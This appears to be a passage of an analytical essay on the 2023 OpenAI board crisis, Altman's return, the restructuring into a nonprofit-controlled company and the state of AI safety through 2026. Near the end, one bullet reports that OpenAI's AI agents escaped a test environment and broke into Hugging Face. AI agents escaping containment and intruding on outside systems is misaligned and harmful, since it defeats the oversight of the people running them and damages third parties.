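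Toner's statement was correct about OpenAI's rules. The board's duty was to humanity, and a company could be so dangerous that closing it would be best. Sutskever accepted that such "extreme circumstances" could exist but thought they definitely did not in November 2023. Toner's remark was a terrible thing to say to people whose jobs were at stake, and it supports the accelerationists' worry that directors like her would accept enormous losses for the mission. It is much weaker evidence of why she had voted to fire Altman several days earlier, because she was answering a threat about what would happen if she didn't reverse that vote.

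### How good was the board's case?

The board could have fired Altman over candour and still been wrong to do so. Under questioning from Eddy, Sutskever admitted that he had taken much of his memo on trust. For example, he wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, and he never checked it with Lightcap. He also had not spoken to the other people named in several of the episodes, saying "It didn't occur to me."

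He had the same problem with GPT-4 Turbo. He had believed he knew Altman's position on whether the model should go through safety review, but told Eddy, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. He also said the process that led to the firing was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

These admissions weaken the memo more than they weaken the candour explanation. Sutskever said he had "fully believed" Murati, so he could have acted sincerely on poor evidence. Murati has since testified herself, and she told Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, that everything she shared with the board was accurate. Toner and McCauley also had complaints from their own dealings with Altman. Sutskever's change of sides that week was not a retraction. He testified that he withdrew his support for the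 firing because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the affair. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings, which contains something awkward for everybody:

- The firing resulted from a loss of trust, and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, "the pace of development", or OpenAI's finances.
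- The old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons.
- The directors had acted within their powers, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.
- Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The first finding contradicts the accelerationist reading almost word for word. The last finding, that Altman's conduct didn't require the board to fire him, leaves open whether the board had good reason to do it. Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

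OpenAI published no written report, so outsiders can't see what WilmerHale based its conclusions on. The review's independence is also open to question. Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI chose Taylor and Summers as directors after close conversations with Altman. Before his return, Altman texted Nadella a proposed board with himself as chief executive, "and then bret handles the investigation". McCauley testified that she had worried about Taylor's closeness to Altman.

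Any such bias would probably have favoured Altman, which makes the finding about pace more believable. Chris Lehane, a communications specialist advising him during the crisis, had insisted that rogue effective altruists were behind the firing, and a review that blamed them would have suited Altman better than one that blamed a loss of trust in him. The finding about product safety deserves more suspicion, because OpenAI had customers to reassure, and announcing that the board had fired its chief executive over unsafe products would have hurt its business.

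### Trust and safety were partly the same issue

Four of the six incidents that McCauley confirmed concern safety reviews or the appointment of a safety expert. That seems to contradict WilmerHale, but the GPT-4 Turbo case suggests how both could be right. The directors complained that Altman had misrepresented what the legal department told him about whether the model needed a review. They could believe this without knowing whether the model was dangerous. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify about nonprofit boards, was asked to assume that Altman had skipped the review and lied about it. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

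The directors' beliefs about AI still mattered, because they made the consequences of being wrong about Altman more serious. Farrow and Marantz report that Sutskever's doubts grew as he became convinced that OpenAI was nearing human-level AI. He told another director that he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have his finger on the button". McCauley said that the board had come to doubt its oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Directors who thought of ChatGPT as ordinary software might have tolerated an untrustworthy chief executive who was making people rich. Murati thought Altman was deceptive but still wanted to keep him.

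The accelerationists therefore have a point when they say that fear of AI contributed to the firing. In *OpenAI #12*, TheZvi dismisses the story of an effective altruist attack as a false narrative spread largely by Altman's allies. That is mostly right about the motive but understates the role of that fear. The clearest example is the dispute over new directors, which was about how much influence safety would have at OpenAI. The board considered several AI safety researchers, while Altman, according to Toner, generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience, and the two sides reached a deadlock.

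The directors could want that influence, or the truth about a safety review, without wanting to slow AI. A review may delay a release by a few weeks or not at all. In the six incidents, McCauley never described Altman refusing a request from the directors to hold back a model. Their first choice to replace him was Murati, who as chief technology officer had helped build the products that a decel would have wanted to delay. They could not have removed him without D'Angelo, whose company sold access to AI models and stood to gain from better ones.

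## Whether the outcome was a defeat for AI safety

The accelerationists could be wrong about why the board fired Altman and still be right that AI safety lost when he came back. But "defeat" could mean that people worried about safety lost power inside OpenAI, that effective altruism lost its standing in the industry, or that AI became less likely to slow down. One of these could happen without the others. Governments could slow AI no matter who ran OpenAI, and a board with no effective altruists could still fund a lot of safety research.

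### Power inside OpenAI

AI safety immediately lost ground on the board when Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified in Musk's lawsuit that she was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Microsoft also gained influence over who sat on the board. California Insider reported that Nadella acknowledged messages in which he vetoed some proposed directors and approved others.

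In 2024 OpenAI closed two research teams that worked on long-term risks. The superalignment team had studied how to keep AI in line with human values and under human control. The AGI readiness team, which included Campbell, had studied the risks of AGI, especially the danger that a few companies would control most of the world's AI. OpenAI let members look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell said about half of her team left instead. She left too, and told the jury that it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without that kind of work.

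OpenAI's own account is more reassuring. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and AI safety researcher who joined the board in August 2024, testified that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, building guardrails, training models to answer safely and monitoring how people used them after release. He also said that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

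Campbell and Kolter could both be right. Much of the work that Kolter described makes current products safer, which customers want anyway, while the disbanded teams prepared for systems that did not exist yet. Kolter also chairs a safety committee that can halt the release of new models. That is a strong formal power, but the old board also had the formal power to fire the chief executive and could not make the firing last.

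In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a public letter to OpenAI's leadership, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had followed the norms of the time and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The company replied the next day that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies to stop them from building models whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and the letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this.

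Outsiders can't tell who is right about the firings, but either way the letter is hard to reconcile with a decisive defeat in 2023. The three wrote that until the week they lost their jobs, they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that this was part of what made OpenAI special. They had some reason to praise these norms, because they wanted OpenAI to restore them. But even just after being publicly dismissed, they described a company where safety researchers had kept a real voice for almost three years after Altman's return.

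### How much Sacks got

Sacks posted a list of demands on the weekend after the firing, so readers can check how far OpenAI moved toward meeting them.

| What Sacks asked for in 2023 | The position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Altman's return | He returned within days |
| A board of founders and investors with "skin in the game" | Altman is the only founder among eight directors, and OpenAI describes the other seven as independent |
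| Conversion of the nonprofit into a C-corp | The business is a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit still appoints its directors |
| Shares for Musk | None |

D'Angelo, who voted to fire Altman, is one of the seven.

The third demand matters most for AI safety. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed freeing the business from the nonprofit's control, which would have come close to what Sacks wanted. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved a version in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time.

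When the deal closed in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. By late 2026 the Foundation's share had fallen to about 22.5 per cent. It also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years (OpenAI). Investors' profits are no longer capped, so money above the old cap that would have gone to the nonprofit now goes to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings.

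Taylor argued in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remains in control and will have more to give away as the business grows. The nonprofit's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making the nonprofit the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held.

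The Foundation's wealth doesn't make it independent of the company. In May 2026 every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Courthouse News, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition that monitors the restructuring, asked whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk" (The Chronicle of Philanthropy). Sacks therefore got about half of what he asked for. The nonprofit kept its legal power, but it's doubtful that this board would ever use it against Altman.

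Musk tried to undo the conversion in court, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert hired by Musk's side, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in its 2023 and 2025 deals without properly checking what it got in return. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission, Schizer replied that it could have had more.

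On 18 May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU). Because the ruling was about a deadline, it doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. The jury was also not deciding whether the directors had good reason to fire Altman, so the trial is useful on that question only for its sworn testimony.

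### Why the staff signed

An unnamed source told The Free Press that almost all of the signatories were in the e/acc camp. The Free Press also quoted Justin Murphy, a writer and self-described accelerationist, who said Altman was "pretty aggressive with filtering out people who were not aligned with him". That may be true, but people can be aligned with Altman without being e/acc.

Campbell signed the letter too. She told the jury that she did so only because she feared that without Altman, employees would end up at Microsoft, which she believed would be even less devoted to safety. Although the letter itself threatened a move to Microsoft, her reason makes sense because nobody would have to go if the threat worked. Employees could therefore sign it whether they were happy to join Microsoft or dreaded it.

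Sutskever had also signed to save the company (Fortune). Both gave their reasons more than two years later, and Campbell had left unhappy, so she may have been inclined to play down her support for Altman. Two people can't refute a claim about "almost all" of more than 700, but they show that we can infer very little from a signature about what the signer thought of AI safety.

Employees had a financial reason to sign the letter, whatever they believed. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* estimated that an engineer who had been at OpenAI for two years could sell about $8 million in profit units, the company's substitute for shares, in the pending sale at an $86 billion valuation. Many senior staff had much more. If OpenAI had collapsed, those units would have been close to worthless, and employees could want to avoid that loss without holding any theory about the will of the universe.

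The staff had also heard mostly one side. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". The directors gave no examples of what Altman had done.

In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development (Korbak and colleagues). They were fewer than one in ten of the company's roughly 4,500 employees that year, and most of the workforce had joined since 2023, so the petition does not show what those who signed the earlier letter believed. But if the e/accs had been in control since 2023, one would not expect hundreds of employees to ask for a way to slow their own employer's work.

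### The reputation of effective altruism

Effective altruism clearly lost standing among investors and executives. Khosla, who later blamed the directors' "religion", was convinced within a day, after talking to Altman, that "there was a kooky board that was doing kooky things", he said in the podcast *Artificial* (2024). Some effective altruists feared that the crisis would hurt their reputation as badly as the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*.

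The hostility continued into November 2025, when Sacks, by then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed the public's dislike of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*).

Accelerationists thought effective altruists had been too hostile to Altman. Effective altruists also criticised themselves, but for different reasons. One commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, complained that it had tried to "play politics" with Altman. The commenter said effective altruists had given him money and credibility in exchange for a board seat without good reason to trust him, avoided criticising him, and then fired him without warning or a chance to defend himself. The commenter wondered whether the lesson was to play politics better or to stop playing, but later added a note saying they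 were no longer confident in the comment.

Verdon's prediction that nobody would ever trust effective altruists again was too strong. The same Free Press article that described the e/accs as in control conceded that their effective altruist rivals "currently dominate policy discussions in Washington". In December 2023, effective altruists had lost influence on OpenAI's board and the goodwill of many investors, but they still had the attention of officials. It is also hard to say how much of the damage to their reputation came from the OpenAI crisis, because Bankman-Fried had been convicted only about two weeks before Altman was fired.

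### Money, competition and a family dispute

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that either movement decided much. He told Dodds that competitive pressure and racing best explain the major events in AI, and that "other ideologies, don't really matter that much".

Microsoft's offer to hire every OpenAI employee explains the outcome well, whatever the employees believed about AI. Altman had told Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, said afterwards, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." The directors did have the legal power to fire him, but Microsoft's offer was enough to defeat them. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" by making the staff's threat to leave far more credible and giving Altman more leverage.

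Hendrycks's account explains less well why the firing happened. Competition would not lead four directors to risk an $86 billion company, or lead three of them to hold out for days after nearly everyone else had changed sides. Their beliefs about their duty mattered, but weren't strong enough to overcome the money on the other side.

If Hendrycks is right, the crisis was worse news for AI safety than the accelerationists thought. They saw bad directors losing to a good chief executive, but on his account better directors would probably have lost too, because staff and investors can always go to a competitor, and a company that restrains itself will fall behind. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* makes a related point, saying that the nonprofit protected against the industry's pursuit of growth at all costs only in theory.

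The philosopher Émile Torres doubts that effective altruism and e/acc are really opposites, and calls their quarrel a "family dispute". Writing in Truthdig, Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet wide, on which the two sit about an inch apart. AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers, is about three feet away. By effective altruism Torres means mainly its longtermist wing, which gives priority to the far future. Both groups want civilisation to grow, spread into space and perhaps leave biological bodies behind. They differ over whether AGI is likely to kill everyone on the way and whether governments should step in.

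The two movements are similar, and Verdon has said that they "align on quite a few things". But people who agree about the distant future can still disagree about the next ten years, and that disagreement matters a great deal to anyone running an AI company. Torres's argument works better as an objection to the phrase "defeat for AI safety". Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, points out that most people who care about responsible AI are not effective altruists. Those who study biased algorithms had no seat on OpenAI's board even before the crisis.

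### The cause of slowing AI

Even if Altman's return to OpenAI was a victory for e/acc, the movement had not won over the US government. Less than a month later, in December 2023, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, rejected e/acc by name at a defence forum. "It's too dangerous," she said, according to The Free Press. "You can't break things when you're talking about AI." President Biden had already issued an executive order on AI safety in October.

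The US government later moved towards the accelerationists' position, mainly because a different president took office. In September 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That argument would be just as popular if Toner were still on OpenAI's board.

Some of the people who won in 2023 later asked to slow down. Jakub Pachocki had resigned in support of Altman on the night of the firing. By September 2026 he was OpenAI's chief scientist, and he wrote that the idea of "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. He added that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

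That same month Altman backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a slowdown. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to shut out smaller ones, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

There is reason to be suspicious of these promises. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) contrasted Altman's call for a slowdown with the reported firing of safety staff. Toner's paper on costly signals suggests asking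 what the maker of each promise would lose by breaking it. OpenAI gives up very little when Altman supports a law that may never pass.

Much less has become binding than the speeches suggest:

- **US law:** Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI in early December 2026, and none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).
- **The White House:** Six companies, including OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported that month. The underlying accord is voluntary.
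- **The European Union:** Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, as The Next Web reported. These powers are binding, but they don't set a speed limit.
- **OpenAI:** The company paused parts of its development of frontier models after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

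OpenAI's pause is the only item on the list that directly slowed anything, and the company does give something up by pausing. But OpenAI can end the pause whenever it likes, which is presumably why twenty House Democrats asked Altman to keep it in place until independent oversight exists (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The pause also followed a security failure, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model, within days of Pachocki's warning.

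Judged by the speed of AI development, people who wanted a slowdown have been losing since 2023. It is much less clear that Altman's return was the cause. If the independent directors had refused to reinstate him, most of OpenAI's staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, which had no nonprofit board to stop them.
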